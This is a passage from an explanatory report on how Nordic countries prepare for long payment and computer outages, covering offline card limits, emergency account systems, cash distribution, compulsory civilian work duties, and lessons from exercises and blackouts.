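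1. The customer inserts the card, and the terminal sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it. The terminal checks the signature using a certificate from the issuer, which the card network has signed in turn. A copied card without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.
2. The customer enters the PIN, and the chip compares it with the one it stores.
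3. The terminal tries to reach the issuer and fails.
4. The terminal compares the price with the floor limit, the most that a shop may accept offline in one purchase at the issuer's risk.
5. The chip adds the price to what the customer has already spent offline. If the total is within the card's offline limit, the chip approves the purchase and produces a code that the issuer can check later.
6. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it to the acquirer when the connection returns.

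Suppose a card has an offline limit of SEK 3,000 and its owner has spent SEK 2,400 since the connection failed. The chip will approve a purchase of SEK 500 but refuse one of SEK 700. The offline total returns to zero the next time the issuer approves a purchase online.

### If the account is empty

The card's chip cannot check the account balance offline. If it approves a purchase that the customer can't cover, the issuer still has to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the customer. In effect, every card with an offline limit includes a small loan, so banks do not give these cards to everybody.

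Shops can use delayed authorisation to accept a phone or a contactless card offline, or a purchase that the chip does not permit. The terminal stores the payment requests and sends them to the issuer once the connection returns. The shop bears the risk, and loses the money if the card turns out to be blocked or the account empty. Finance Finland says issuers approve most of these delayed payments.

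A shop can avoid this risk by insisting on chip and PIN, but it will turn away customers who have left their card at home or forgotten their PIN after years of tapping. In Finland, 78 per cent of terminal payments are contactless, and a growing share of those are made by phone.

### What an offline payment still needs

Offline card payments still require electricity and a working terminal and till. Finance Finland's assessment assumes that the terminal and till work and that only the connection has failed. Offline cards would have done little for Coop's Swedish shops in 2021, because their tills had stopped working.

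Until the connection returns, the payment terminal may hold the only complete record of a sale. If it breaks or an attacker wipes it before then, the shop may be unable to prove what its customers owe. Printed receipts would help if the shop keeps its copies.

The shop also has to trust the signatures. If someone learned to forge them, an offline terminal could not tell a fake card from a real one, whereas with a connection the issuer could at least check that the account exists. Forgery seems a less remote risk since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

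A shop doesn't receive the money from an offline payment until the banks settle it. If the issuer has lost its own records, the shop may still have to wait, even if it submits a complete and accurate list of what it is owed.

### Sweden's seven days

In March 2025 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, thought the technology for offline card payments was largely ready, but that nobody had settled how to limit abuse or who should bear the credit risk (*Payments Report 2025*, 2025). Estonia and Latvia had dealt with such questions by law. The Riksbank instead negotiated an agreement with banks, card networks, acquirers, shop chains and fuel companies, which it published in October (*Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden*, 2025).

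The scheme covers food, pharmacy products and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. The parties divided the work as follows:

- **Card networks** set a floor limit of at least SEK 2,000 (about €200) for shops selling these goods, which they identify by the category code they give each business.
- **Issuers** give each new card an offline limit that would cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. They raise the limit on older cards remotely or replace the cards.
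- **Acquirers** update the terminals.
- **Shops** make sure that their terminals always try to connect first and can store seven days of offline payments.

The agreement says only that the companies "shall strive to" do these things. Each bank settles its exact offline limit privately with the Riksbank. This secrecy makes the scheme harder to abuse, but customers can't plan their spending because they discover the limit only when their card stops working.

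The scheme started on time on 1 July 2026. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) says it covers the vast majority of Visa and Mastercard cards that seven banks have issued to adults. It leaves out several groups:

- people under 18, and adults whom banks will not allow to overdraw;
- many customers of other banks, whose cards may work only to a limited extent;
- people who have only a phone with them;
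- drivers at unstaffed petrol stations.

The floor limit is also too low for lorries. If diesel costs SEK 20 a litre, SEK 2,000 buys 100 litres, which is plenty for a car but only a quarter of a 400-litre lorry tank. A haulier delivering food would need another way to pay.

Some cards may not be ready for offline payments even though their owners qualify. Iceland started a similar scheme on the same date, and a notice reposted by regalert.today tells Icelanders to make one ordinary purchase with chip and PIN to load the offline authorisation onto the card. Swedish banks that update older cards remotely probably have the same problem with customers who always tap.

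The Riksbank's next project is a 2026 study with Swish, the mobile payment service that Swedish banks own, on whether an offline version is feasible. Small businesses often name Swish as their fallback if their internet connection fails, but the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) points out that Swish also needs some form of internet connection. A shop could still use it over the mobile network if only its broadband were down.

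### Phones that work offline in Denmark

By April 2026, adults with a Danish card could pay offline for at least a week in most of Denmark's nationwide supermarket chains, using the card or a phone wallet such as Apple Pay, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. The council expected 40 per cent of pharmacies to join the scheme in June and the rest by the end of September.

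Danmarks Nationalbank's *Payment recommendations for merchants in physical commerce* describes two methods that Danish shops can use. In local authorisation, the chip approves the purchase, as in Sweden. Deferred authorisation, the Danish name for storing the request and sending it later, is the method that works with phones, but a shop usually needs an extra agreement with its acquirer to use it. The central bank also advises shops to give staff written instructions and training, since staff may have to switch the terminal to offline mode when they can't reach head office.

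Denmark has already used its offline payment scheme in a real failure. The payment company Nets had technical faults in July 2025 and May 2026. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) says that many grocery customers did not notice the second fault because the offline scheme was running by then. This is good evidence that the terminals and stored payments work. But customers could also use cash and bank transfers that day, and the outage was too short to show what happens when a week's payments accumulate.

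Phone wallets account for one in three payments in Danish shops, so a scheme without them would have excluded many customers. Including them probably leaves shops with more of the risk, if the liability rules that Finance Finland describes also apply in Denmark. Sweden's choice protects shops better but excludes more customers.

### When the bank itself is down

Offline card payments help when the connection fails but the banks' systems still work. If an attack destroys a bank's systems, its customers may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, even if every payment terminal is online.

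In December 2025 Danmarks Nationalbank recommended a safety net for when a bank's systems fail, which its governor, Christian Kettel Thomsen, explained in the speech *Danish economy, financial risks and cash* (Thomsen, 2025). Every bank would continuously send a small amount of data on its customers' accounts, balances and cards to a shared "data vault". Each would also keep an emergency platform, separate from its normal systems. If those systems failed, the bank would load its data from the vault onto the platform, and customers could then see their balances, use their cards, receive wages and transfer money. Because all the banks would use one data format, a bank whose platform also failed could use another bank's platform.

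O'Dwyer (2026), in *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks*, calls the Danish central bank's proposal a "Dormant Emergency Bank" and describes it as protection against a prolonged AI-driven cyberattack. The name is a little misleading, since the proposal is for a shared store of data and many separate platforms. Danmarks Nationalbank's own summary, *Emergency preparedness for critical financial sector activities in extreme scenarios*, refers more generally to cyberattacks and physical sabotage.

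It does not exist yet. Work on the idea began in 2023, according to the Danish financial sector's forum for operational resilience (FSOR, 2026). Thomsen said it would need legislation and investment. At the end of August 2026 the central bank was still recommending it, while banks worked out which of their activities mattered most (Danmarks Nationalbank's *Governor Ulrik Nødgaard's presentation at PSD3 & Open Banking* (2026)).

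Finland's Financial Stability Authority has run a national emergency account system since 2022. Under an Act that took effect that July, banks regularly report their customers' accounts and debit cards to the authority. If a bank suffered a severe and prolonged failure, its customers could use the system to make transfers within Finland, receive payments, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain machines (Bank of Finland, *Securing daily payments*). The Bank of Finland would carry payments to and from the emergency accounts through its own contingency system (Bank of Finland, 2023).

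If, for example, an employer's bank is working but an employee's bank is not, the employer's bank sends the wages through the Bank of Finland to the employee's emergency account, and the employee buys food with their usual debit card. The state does not need to open millions of new accounts during a crisis, because it already has the details. The state might still have to limit normal services at every bank, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments*.

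Finland's central system lets one authority prepare for every bank, but it also gives attackers a single target. Denmark's separate platforms would avoid some of this danger, but many of them would have to be built and tested. Both designs rely on copied records, which an intruder may already have altered. Neither would help a shop with no connection, so a country also needs cards that work offline.

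### Cash from the vault to the shop and back

Cash needs no bank at the moment of payment, and it settles the debt at once. After a ransomware attack on the American payment company BridgePay in February 2026, some merchants and local governments accepted only cash (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). But people have to get the cash first, and most of the steps in distributing it now involve a computer.

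| Step | What it normally depends on | A slower way |
|---|---|---|
| A bank orders notes from a vault or depot | Ordering software, the bank's account at the central bank | A signed order, settled later |
| Staff count and pack the notes | Counting machines, stock records | Counting by hand |
| A security van delivers them | Route software, vehicle tracking, alarms, fuel | Printed routes, radios, an escort |
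| A customer withdraws them | Cash machine, power, a link to the bank | A staffed counter with a printed list of balances and a cap |
| A shop takes them | Till, change | A cash box and a price list |
| The shop pays in its takings | Collection bookings, counting machines, bank records | A sealed bag and a signed receipt |

Withdrawing cash is probably the hardest step to replace. RTÉ reports that most Swedish bank branches no longer handle cash, so there may be no counter where a clerk could work from a printed list. If cash machines stop working, people then have to rely mainly on the notes they already have at home, and around eight in ten Swedes told the Riksbank that they had some.

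Those notes can also stop circulating. Normally a shop's takings go to a depot, which sends them back out to cash machines. If the machines are down, a household can spend its SEK 1,000 only once, and the notes then stay in the supermarket's safe. An employer could recirculate them by paying wages in cash, but it would have to get them from the supermarket, perhaps in exchange for a written promise to repay.

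The volume of cash payments would also be a problem. Danes used cash for only 9 per cent of payments in shops in 2025. If every digital payment method failed and people kept buying the same things, shops would have to handle about eleven times as many cash payments and have enough change for them.

Sweden has tried to stop its cash system from declining. Since 1 July 2026, the law has required food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with certain exceptions (Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*). Banks must offer people enough places to deposit cash, and businesses must have access to services for getting change and depositing their takings. Without these services, the duty to accept cash would not last long, because shops that couldn't get change or deposit their takings would have good reason to look for an exception.

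The law does not cover petrol stations as such, although fuel is one of the three essential goods in the card scheme. Other businesses may still refuse cash, as the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains. Denmark generally requires all physical shops to take cash.

The Riksbank's preparedness rules also apply to companies that store, count and transport cash. In 2025 the Riksbank collected information from all twelve companies covered by the rules, including banks, and judged that they met the requirements for peacetime crises well enough. It did not examine the wartime requirements until 2026.

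### How many countries can do this?

The Nordic schemes are unusual. In a survey of 25 central banks published by the think tank OMFIF on 1 December 2026, 92 per cent said that offline payment was unavailable in their country or existed only in a limited or proprietary form. According to Chlup, in *Centrální banky se bojí kyberútoků na platební systémy*, about half of these banks had a limited or closed scheme, often just for food, medicine and fuel, and the other half had no scheme at all. The remaining two banks (8 per cent) said that offline payment would be widely available.

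A country like Sweden could therefore be among the 92 per cent, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten countries would be helpless. The sample was also small. More than 70 per cent of the banks thought that losing their country's largest payment provider for 24 hours would be a significant or critical threat to financial stability, which makes the lack of fallbacks harder to excuse.

OMFIF's partner in the survey was Giesecke+Devrient, a German company that makes banknotes and payment cards and sells technology for digital currencies. The study presents central bank digital money as a possible remedy, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026) quotes a company executive saying the technology is ready. The company's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedy, but much less so about the survey answers, since central banks have little to gain by admitting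 that they have no backup.

When a shop accepts an offline card payment, it receives a claim that it cannot use until the connection returns. Fully offline digital money would avoid this by moving the value directly from the customer's device to the shop's, so the shop could pay its baker with it the same afternoon. But someone who broke into a device might copy the money and spend it twice, and no bank would see this until later. According to Tronco, Federal Reserve staff looked in 2024 for a fully offline digital system in everyday use and found none.

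### Day eight

Suppose a Swedish town loses all data connections on a Monday, but the power and the tills keep working. A household has one card with an offline limit of SEK 3,000 and spends SEK 400 a day on food, medicine and fuel. By Sunday night it has spent SEK 2,800. On day eight, the chip declines a SEK 400 purchase because it would exceed the limit.

The seven-day figure is based on an estimate of how much the household spends. If the same household gets nervous and spends SEK 1,500 on the first day, its card stops working on Friday. The chip limits would allow a couple with two such cards to keep paying for two weeks. Banks cannot raise the limits during the outage because they have to connect to a chip to change its limit.

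The town's supermarket sells SEK 200,000 of goods a day, SEK 180,000 of it by card. After a week offline, it has taken only SEK 140,000 in cash, and its terminals hold SEK 1.26 million in payments it has not received. It still owes its staff and wholesaler for that week. The terminals may also be full, because the agreement only requires them to store seven days of payments.

On day eight the manager could take only cash, write down what each customer owes, or close. If the terminals have room and the shop has arranged delayed authorisation, it could also keep accepting cards at its own risk. If 2 per cent of those payments later failed, it would lose SEK 3,600 a day. A shop that keeps 3 per cent of its sales as profit earns SEK 6,000 a day, so it could absorb that loss for a while. If 5 per cent of the payments failed, it would lose SEK 9,000 a day and do better to close.

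A government guarantee to cover failed payments could keep food shops open in a long disruption. If Sweden's eight million adults each spent SEK 1,000 on essentials in the second week of a disruption, shops would sell about SEK 8 billion of goods. If 2 per cent of these payments failed, the guarantee would cost SEK 160 million, less than half a per cent of the extra money that parliament approved for civil defence up to 2030. Even if fraud pushed failures to 20 per cent, the cost would be SEK 1.6 billion, a modest price for keeping the country's food shops open. Finance Finland accepts that governments and companies would have to consider financial support for shops and banks in a long disruption, but Sweden's published agreement does not provide any.

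The government would have to give the guarantee before the outage, because a terminal not set up for delayed authorisation will decline cards with or without a guarantee.

If the network came back for even an hour on day five, the supermarket could send in its stored payments and free its terminals' memory. But a card's count resets only when its owner makes a purchase that the bank approves online, so a household that bought nothing during that hour would still run out of offline payments on day eight.

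## Who can be ordered to keep essential services running?

A shop that can still take payment also needs staff, and it needs more of them when it works on paper. When a cashier scans a bag of rice, the software finds the price, adds up the bill, lowers the stock count and may order more. Without the software, staff have to do each of these tasks separately, and also check the sums and carry the forms.

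In an invented example, a pharmacy dispenses 300 prescriptions a day, and each takes four minutes with a computer. On paper each takes ten minutes, because staff have to write the label and check the patient's other medicines by hand. The daily work rises from 20 hours of staff time to 50.

staff hours = prescriptions × minutes each ÷ 60

The pharmacy needs 20 hours of work a day with the computer and 50 without it. If each person works seven and a half hours, that means seven people instead of three. If the other four don't come, the three can dispense 135 prescriptions a day, and 165 patients have to wait. After the repair, typing in two weeks of paper records takes another 140 hours, at two minutes per prescription.

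Some jobs also need someone there day and night. A week has 168 hours, so watching one refrigerator's thermometer takes four or five full-time workers.

A computer failure leaves many office workers with little to do, but few of them will know how to do skilled work such as dispensing medicine. Employers can offer overtime, borrow staff or ask for volunteers. If that isn't enough, some governments can order people to work, though usually only in war or when war threatens.

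### Sweden's total defence duty

Swedish citizens and everyone else living in Sweden have a total defence duty from the year they turn 16 to the year they turn 70. The Swedish government's bill *En modern personalförsörjning av det civila försvaret* (2026) describes the duty's three forms: military service, civil duty and general national service.

Civil duty works much like conscription. The state trains people for up to 320 days for a particular wartime post and can then call them back for refresher courses. They must serve during heightened alert, which applies only in war or when war threatens. The government can also call them in earlier if the country's defence readiness requires it.

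This duty was inactive from 2010. In December 2023 the government revived refresher training for people with experience in municipal rescue services or electricity supply, and in October 2024 it added basic courses of up to 60 days in the same two fields. Civil duty has applied in full since January 2026, and people can now serve in 19 kinds of civilian work.

Sweden's civil-duty programme is still small. In 2025, 895 people did refresher training for civil duty, according to Plikt- och prövningsverket, the conscription agency. When MSB, as the civil defence agency was then called, reported on its plans, about 3,000 people with earlier training had civil-duty posts in the rescue services. The agency wants 16,000 by 2035, which would double the rescue workforce under heightened alert, according to its successor, Myndigheten för civilt försvar (2026). The electricity sector held its first course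 in November 2025 and aims for 1,000 people by 2028, according to Försvarsdepartementet's *Nästa steg för utökad civilplikt* (2025).

Few people called up for civil duty would help to run a food warehouse. *Plikten kallar*, the report of the official inquiry Utredningen om det civila försvarets personalförsörjning, concluded that civil duty suits only certain activities and named five areas that need it: rescue services, electricity, health care, electronic communications and guard work.

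Food wholesalers and shops would have to rely mainly on general national service, which involves no peacetime training. The government can order it only under heightened alert, for work of particular importance to total defence, and can limit it to one region or activity. People then have to do one of three things:

- stay in their current job;
- serve under a volunteer agreement they have already signed;
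- do work that the Public Employment Service assigns to them.

To keep a cashier at work, the government must order general national service, and officials must also decide which employers the order covers and which of their employees have to stay. The Public Employment Service makes both decisions for private companies, except those that are especially important for payments, where the Riksbank does. A volunteer with an agreement has to report as soon as the government gives the general order.

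The law can stop agency workers from leaving their staffing agency, but it doesn't oblige them to stay at the warehouse where they work. The government considered changing this and decided against it, partly because officials would struggle to choose between customers of the same agency. A warehouse that relies heavily on temporary pickers could therefore lose them when it needs them most, unless the Public Employment Service assigns them back.

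### Finland's work obligation, and two neighbours

Finland can declare a state of emergency when there is no danger of war, but doing so gives it few powers over workers. The Emergency Powers Act, which the legal database Finlex publishes in English, requires residents aged 18 to 67 to do essential work only if there is an armed attack or a threat of one. Officials must first find that milder measures are not enough. Those measures include making it harder to resign and requiring employers outside essential sectors to hire only the jobseekers that officials send them.

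In a major disaster, a pandemic or a hybrid attack, the government can order only trained health workers to work. Each order lasts two weeks, and the government can renew it once. If it declares an emergency on economic grounds, as it might after an accidental computer failure, it cannot order anyone to work.

If there is a hybrid attack, officials can order licensed hauliers to carry essential goods. A lorry firm might then have to collect food from a warehouse where officials could not order extra people to load it.

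Norway's Civil Defence drafts residents aged 18 to 55 and can use them in peacetime disasters as well as in war. In 2025 the Norwegian government proposed powers to direct civilian workers in war or when war threatens. Germany's constitution allows compulsory civilian work for defence, but generally only after parliament has declared a state of tension or defence. The German military service law that took effect in January 2026 requires young men to fill in a questionnaire but does not create compulsory civilian service.

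| Power | Who may have to work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish civil duty | People with a civil-duty post | Heightened alert, or earlier if defence readiness requires it |
| Swedish general national service | Anyone from 16 to 70 | Heightened alert and a government order |
| Finnish general work obligation | Residents aged 18 to 67 | Armed attack or the threat of one |
| Finnish health work obligation | Trained health workers aged 18 to 67 | Also a major disaster, pandemic or hybrid attack |
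| Norwegian Civil Defence | Selected residents aged 18 to 55 | Peacetime disasters and war |
| German civilian service for defence | Men liable for military service, and women aged 18 to 55 for medical work | State of defence, or for men also a state of tension |

In a peacetime computer failure, the Swedish government could therefore not order a single extra person into a food warehouse.

### From the decision to the workplace

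Sweden began its first modern call-up for civil duty with letters telling nearly 20,000 people that they might have to serve, according to MSB's *Nu aktiveras civilplikten inom räddningstjänstområdet*. From February 2024, MSB sent a second letter to those who did not already have a wartime post, asking about their fitness and their job. It passed the names of suitable people to the conscription agency, which decided whom to enrol. The first refresher courses began in September 2024, about nine months after the government's decision, which is reasonable for building a reserve but far too slow for an emergency that has already started.

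General national service would have to move faster. Suppose Sweden is on heightened alert and a wholesaler that has lost its warehouse software needs 40 more pickers:

1. The government orders general national service for food distribution in that region.
2. The Public Employment Service decides that the order covers the wholesaler and its staff.
3. The wholesaler asks for 40 people and describes the work.
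4. The Public Employment Service chooses them and checks that nobody else has already claimed them.
5. Each person receives an order and travels to the warehouse.
6. A supervisor checks who they are, shows them the work and records their hours.

The fourth step is probably the hardest to do without a network. The Swedish conscription agency keeps its register in peacetime but handles most of the data electronically. Finland's labour ministry sets up its work obligation register only after an emergency has begun, using data from the population, pension and health-worker registers. If those systems are down, officials would have to start from whatever lists they had already printed.

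The order could be issued on paper. A Finnish work order must include the person's name, the employer, the address, the task and the time at which the person must accept the work. A supervisor can check it against an identity card without using a database. Finnish officials may also call people to register by publishing a notice, so they don't need everyone's current address. A driving licence doesn't show whether somebody is a pharmacist, so each region would need a printed list of licensed staff. Security checks for sensitive posts would have to take place in advance.

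The law protects workers' pay in Sweden and Finland, but a digital outage could stop them from receiving it. Swedes who stay in their jobs keep their normal wages, and those with assigned work get the usual terms for that work. If an employer doesn't pay them, the state owes them the money. Finnish workers get the wages set by the relevant collective agreement and can return to their old job afterwards. Workers whose bank is down would still need food and transport that week, so their employer would have to provide cash, meals or lifts to work.

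### Two employers, one electrician

An electrician may work for a power company, volunteer for a defence organisation and have a military post. All three organisations could have complete staff lists and still be short of staff in a crisis, because they may all need the same electrician at once.

Sweden's basic rule is that nobody should have more than one wartime task. A posting under military service or civil duty takes precedence over general national service, but officials can cancel the posting if the person would be more useful elsewhere. For example, the armed forces have released conscripts who worked for the police.

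Many employers already register their wartime staff with the conscription agency so that it can spot conflicting assignments. Registration doesn't oblige the employee to do anything. The Swedish inquiry wanted to register only people with volunteer agreements, and the National Board of Health and Welfare warned that listing everyone could give a false sense of security. The Swedish government proposes to make registration compulsory for all wartime staff from January 2027, because people with several jobs could otherwise appear in several plans without anyone noticing.

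Registering everyone seems the better choice, as long as employers keep the list up to date. Registration takes little work compared with the disruption of finding out during a war that a hospital and an army unit expect the same nurse. However, someone still has to settle the disputes that a register reveals. Swedish employers now try to agree among themselves, and the county boards that could give an opinion have no formal power to decide. In May 2026 the government asked three agencies to propose a better method by 11 January 2027.

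### Is it forced labour?

Compulsory service in Sweden seriously restricts people's liberty, even when the work is as simple as moving boxes. Swedes who deliberately stay away can go to prison for up to a year if their absence causes considerable harm. The conscription agency can give people a wartime post without hearing their views first, and they cannot appeal the decision.

The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 bans most work that people do under threat of a penalty. It makes an exception for emergencies such as war, fire, flood, famine and epidemics, and more generally anything that endangers "the existence or the well-being of the whole or part of the population". A computer failure that stopped food or medicine from reaching people could qualify, but one that caused only a week of inconvenience would not. The exception gives governments a reason to end each order once the danger has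 passed. Finland's two-week limit on orders to health workers encourages the same thing.

Peacetime training is harder to justify this way, because no emergency exists yet. The convention separately exempts military service, but only for purely military work, and a course for electricity workers does not qualify. Governments would probably have to argue that such training is a normal civic obligation, which the convention also allows. That argument is easier to defend for a 60-day course than for a 320-day one.

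The burden also falls unevenly. Sweden's conscription agency planned to assess about 30,000 people born in 2008, of whom around 10,000 would start military or civil training in 2027 and 2028, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *30008 young people called for conscription*. They may state a preference for the type of training, but the agency decides, according to Plikt- och prövningsverket's *Mönstringsboken*. In Finland, the peacetime obligation applies to people who have health training and still work in health care, so a nurse who has left for an office job is exempt, while former colleagues who stayed have to work more. Finland used this power in the 2020 pandemic and extended it by decree, as Finlex's *Statsrådets förordning om fortsatt utövning av befogenheten i enlighet med 95 §* (2020) records.

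Even a fair order may go to the wrong person. Finnish officials must consider a worker's age, health, education and experience, and may not take someone who has to stay home with a child because nobody else can provide care. But an official filling 40 places from a paper list has little time to check all this. Työterveyslaitos (2026), Finland's institute of occupational health, warned in its comments on a new emergency powers act that moving staff to work they lack the skills for, or lengthening their hours, creates a safety risk. It wants clear instructions prepared in advance.

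Orders also move nurses and electricians between workplaces without increasing their number. Moving them helps if their usual workplace is closed, but may do harm if they are taken from another hospital.

### People who have already agreed

These problems are a good reason to recruit people before an emergency. Under Sweden's *Frivilligförordningen* (2024), public agencies can sign agreements with volunteers from the age of 16, or 18 for the armed forces. Each agreement must state the kind of service, how much is required and how long the agreement lasts. Signing is voluntary, but volunteers have to serve once the government orders general national service.

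Retired staff would be especially useful because some have done the work on paper. Many are too old for compulsory service, so they would have to agree to work. The bill would extend general national service to other agreements to work under heightened alert, which could include a municipality's contract with a retired nurse.

In Finland, a proposal from September 2026 would let officials order men who chose civilian service over military service to do civil defence work and refresher training, according to Demokraatti's *Siviilipalvelus remonttiin* (2026). Rautiainen (2026), in *Palomiesten reservi poikkeusoloihin on rakennettavissa*, argues that the rescue services don't have enough people for wartime and that Finland could build a reserve of firefighters.

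Unlike any of the compulsory powers, an ordinary employment contract can apply in peacetime, which is a large advantage. A pharmacy chain could pay retired employees for two days' practice a year if they promise to come in when its computers fail, whatever the cause. Sweden has roughly 1,400 pharmacies. If each paid four such people SEK 5,000 a year each, the reserve would cost SEK 28 million a year, before wages for any emergency work. This looks like good value, although the pharmacies might not find 5,600 willing people, and some of those who agreed would be ill, away or caring for grandchildren when they were needed.

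Employers should therefore sign up more reservists than they need and keep a paper list of their names, addresses and skills. If half of the reservists turn up, the pharmacy in the first example has five people instead of three and can dispense 225 prescriptions a day instead of 135.

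## What have national exercises and large outages shown?

Governments hold national exercises to test whether preparations such as lists of reservists would work, but most exercises leave the computers on. Officials and company staff receive messages about an imaginary failure and work out what they would do. Real outages are a harder test, because shops, hospitals and residents have no script and don't know when the outage will end.

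### What did the exercises switch off?

The table compares five large exercises with a drill in which Taiwan slowed down people's mobile internet.

| Exercise | Imagined emergency | Length | Participants | What the public lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, TIETO24 | Disruption of energy and its logistics | March to October 2024, with an intensive phase at the end | 850 people | Nothing |
| Sweden, total defence exercise 2020 | A security crisis that leads to war | Several stages, partly delayed by the pandemic | Agencies, municipalities, regions, companies, armed forces | Nothing |
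| Germany, LÜKEX 2023 | A cyberattack on the government's own computers | Two days | Federal and state authorities | Nothing |
| Switzerland, 2014 | A long power shortage during a flu pandemic | Three weeks | Federal government, cantons, army, infrastructure operators | Nothing |
| North America, GridEx VII (2023) | Cyber and physical attacks on the power grid | Two days | About 15,000 people | Nothing |
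| Taiwan, August 2026 | An attack on communications | 30 minutes in each of two regions | Mobile users in 14 cities and counties | 99 per cent of normal mobile data speed |

Finland has held TIETO exercises since the late 1970s, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies*. Digipooli, the industry pool that organises them, calls TIETO the country's largest test of how authorities and critical companies share information in a widespread disruption in its official report, *TIETO24 Harjoituskertomus* (2025). The 2024 exercise ended with a role-playing game, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO24 exercise develops society’s preparedness for hybrid threats* (2024). Technology Industries of Finland's *TIETO26 Exercise* reports participants from more than 170 organisations.

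Digipooli judged that TIETO24 went well and followed its plan. This is weak evidence of readiness, since an exercise can run well and still show that a country is badly prepared. Foreign observers thought the main lesson was the importance of exchanging information, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Observers of the TIETO24 exercise* (2024). Technology Industries of Finland reports that Swedes who joined the 2022 exercise valued the new contacts because they now knew whom to approach about what, though in a network failure they would also need to know where those people work.

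The Swedish exercise was the first of its kind in more than 30 years. Participants came to understand their wartime tasks better, but the evaluation found unclear responsibilities and a need for more secure communications. The German evaluation recommended that authorities decide in advance which tasks they must continue and how to do them without their usual computers. American auditors had asked federal agencies to do the same before the year 2000.

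The main technical lesson in Switzerland was that the authorities needed a data network that would survive a long power cut. GridEx, an exercise that electricity companies in the United States and Canada hold every two years, has also repeatedly drawn attention to the telephone and data links that engineers need to restart a grid.

### Twelve weeks and one afternoon

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and disabled the island's power, water, telephones, ports and roads at the same time. Card payments and cash machines both failed. Banks' cash orders rose by 700 per cent, to eight times their normal level. The Federal Reserve flew in cash, but washed-out roads and bridges kept it from reaching some of the places that needed it.

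Other supplies had the same problem. About a week after the storm, CNN reported that some 10,000 containers of food, water, medicine and other goods were sitting at the port of San Juan. Only a fifth of lorry drivers had returned to work, so a larger stockpile at the port would have helped very little. Some drivers had no fuel or could not get past blocked roads, and companies struggled to reach others because the mobile network was down.

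On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday, and most customers had it back by the next morning. European investigators found that rising voltage had made power stations disconnect one after another. They found no sign of a cyberattack.

| Service | Puerto Rico, 2017 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Cards and cash machines failed, and banks needed far more cash for weeks | Many terminals and cash machines failed, so shops took cash or closed |
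| Fuel | Long queues, with too few drivers and passable roads to distribute it | Many stations could not pump until power returned |
| Communications | Nearly all mobile masts failed at first | Mobile service faded during the afternoon as batteries at the masts ran down |
| Health | Months of interrupted care, and shortages of medical supplies abroad | Hospitals used generators and postponed some treatment |

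The outages differed in harm mostly because some lasted longer than others. During the Iberian blackout, people could get through one spring afternoon on the food and cash they had, and hospital generators did not need a second delivery of diesel. People still died, including three members of one family in Galicia, apparently from the fumes of a generator they were running at home.

Researchers led by Nishant Kishore at Harvard surveyed 3,299 households in Puerto Rico in early 2018. Between Hurricane Maria and the end of 2017, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. The families attributed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted health care. A George Washington University study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018. Neither study can separate the effects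 of lost communications from those of lost power, but both suggest that most of the deaths came after the storm had passed.

The hurricane also disrupted Puerto Rico's pharmaceutical industry, which had more than 50 plants. Harvey and Montgomery write that lost production of intravenous fluid bags forced hospitals around the world to find ways of treating patients without them. A country can therefore lose medical supplies when factories abroad fail, even if its own computers work.

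Both events are imperfect guides to a cyberattack. The power failed first, so they overstate how badly losing only computers would affect lighting and water. But recovery was easier in two ways. The mainland United States could send cash, crews and generators to Puerto Rico, and France and Morocco supplied electricity to help restart the Spanish grid. Engineers also had no reason to think an intruder would undo their repairs. An attack on many countries could remove both advantages.

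### An outage without a culprit

In mid-November 2026 several American systems failed within days of one another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off, Microsoft's Outlook email failed worldwide, banking services slowed and the National Security Agency's internal communications system went down. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had seen no sign of malicious activity behind the FAA stoppage.

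Andersen's statement covers only the flights. He referred a question about the National Security Agency to the Defense Department, so his remarks don't rule out an attack on the other systems. But officials did not attribute the failures to a coordinated attack, and four faults in a few days could be a coincidence.

The cause of an outage matters a great deal to the people running the response, although Andersen argued that it matters less than the outcome because people care about clean water and groceries on the shelves. Responders can reverse a faulty update and reconnect, but if an intruder caused the outage, reconnecting too early may let the intruder back in. The cause can also determine which laws apply. In Sweden, for example, officials can use their wartime powers only if there is at least a danger of war.

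### What a discussion can establish

Discussion exercises are good at revealing confusion about who does what. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) describes a hypothetical security analyst who notices a stolen password being used but doesn't know who may approve disabling the account. A company can discover this problem by asking the analyst, at almost no cost and without disconnecting any systems.

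Exercises can also bring together people who will have to cooperate across borders. The US exercise Cyber Storm IX had 2,200 participants from 11 countries and set up communication channels for future incidents, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* describes a smaller exercise that explored how well government and private participants could deal with a capable state that had extensive freedom to attack infrastructure. The exercise led to recommendations that included information sharing.

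Economic policy is another suitable subject for national exercises. Harvey and Montgomery think such exercises could have given American officials tested policies before the pandemic, when hastily created support programmes suffered widespread fraud. Officials discussing such programmes in advance would probably have asked how to check claims, but they could not have measured how many people would cheat.

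Numbers from a game need even more caution. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a Taiwan crisis game for members of two House committees. The lawmakers played the United States, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways, airports and the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

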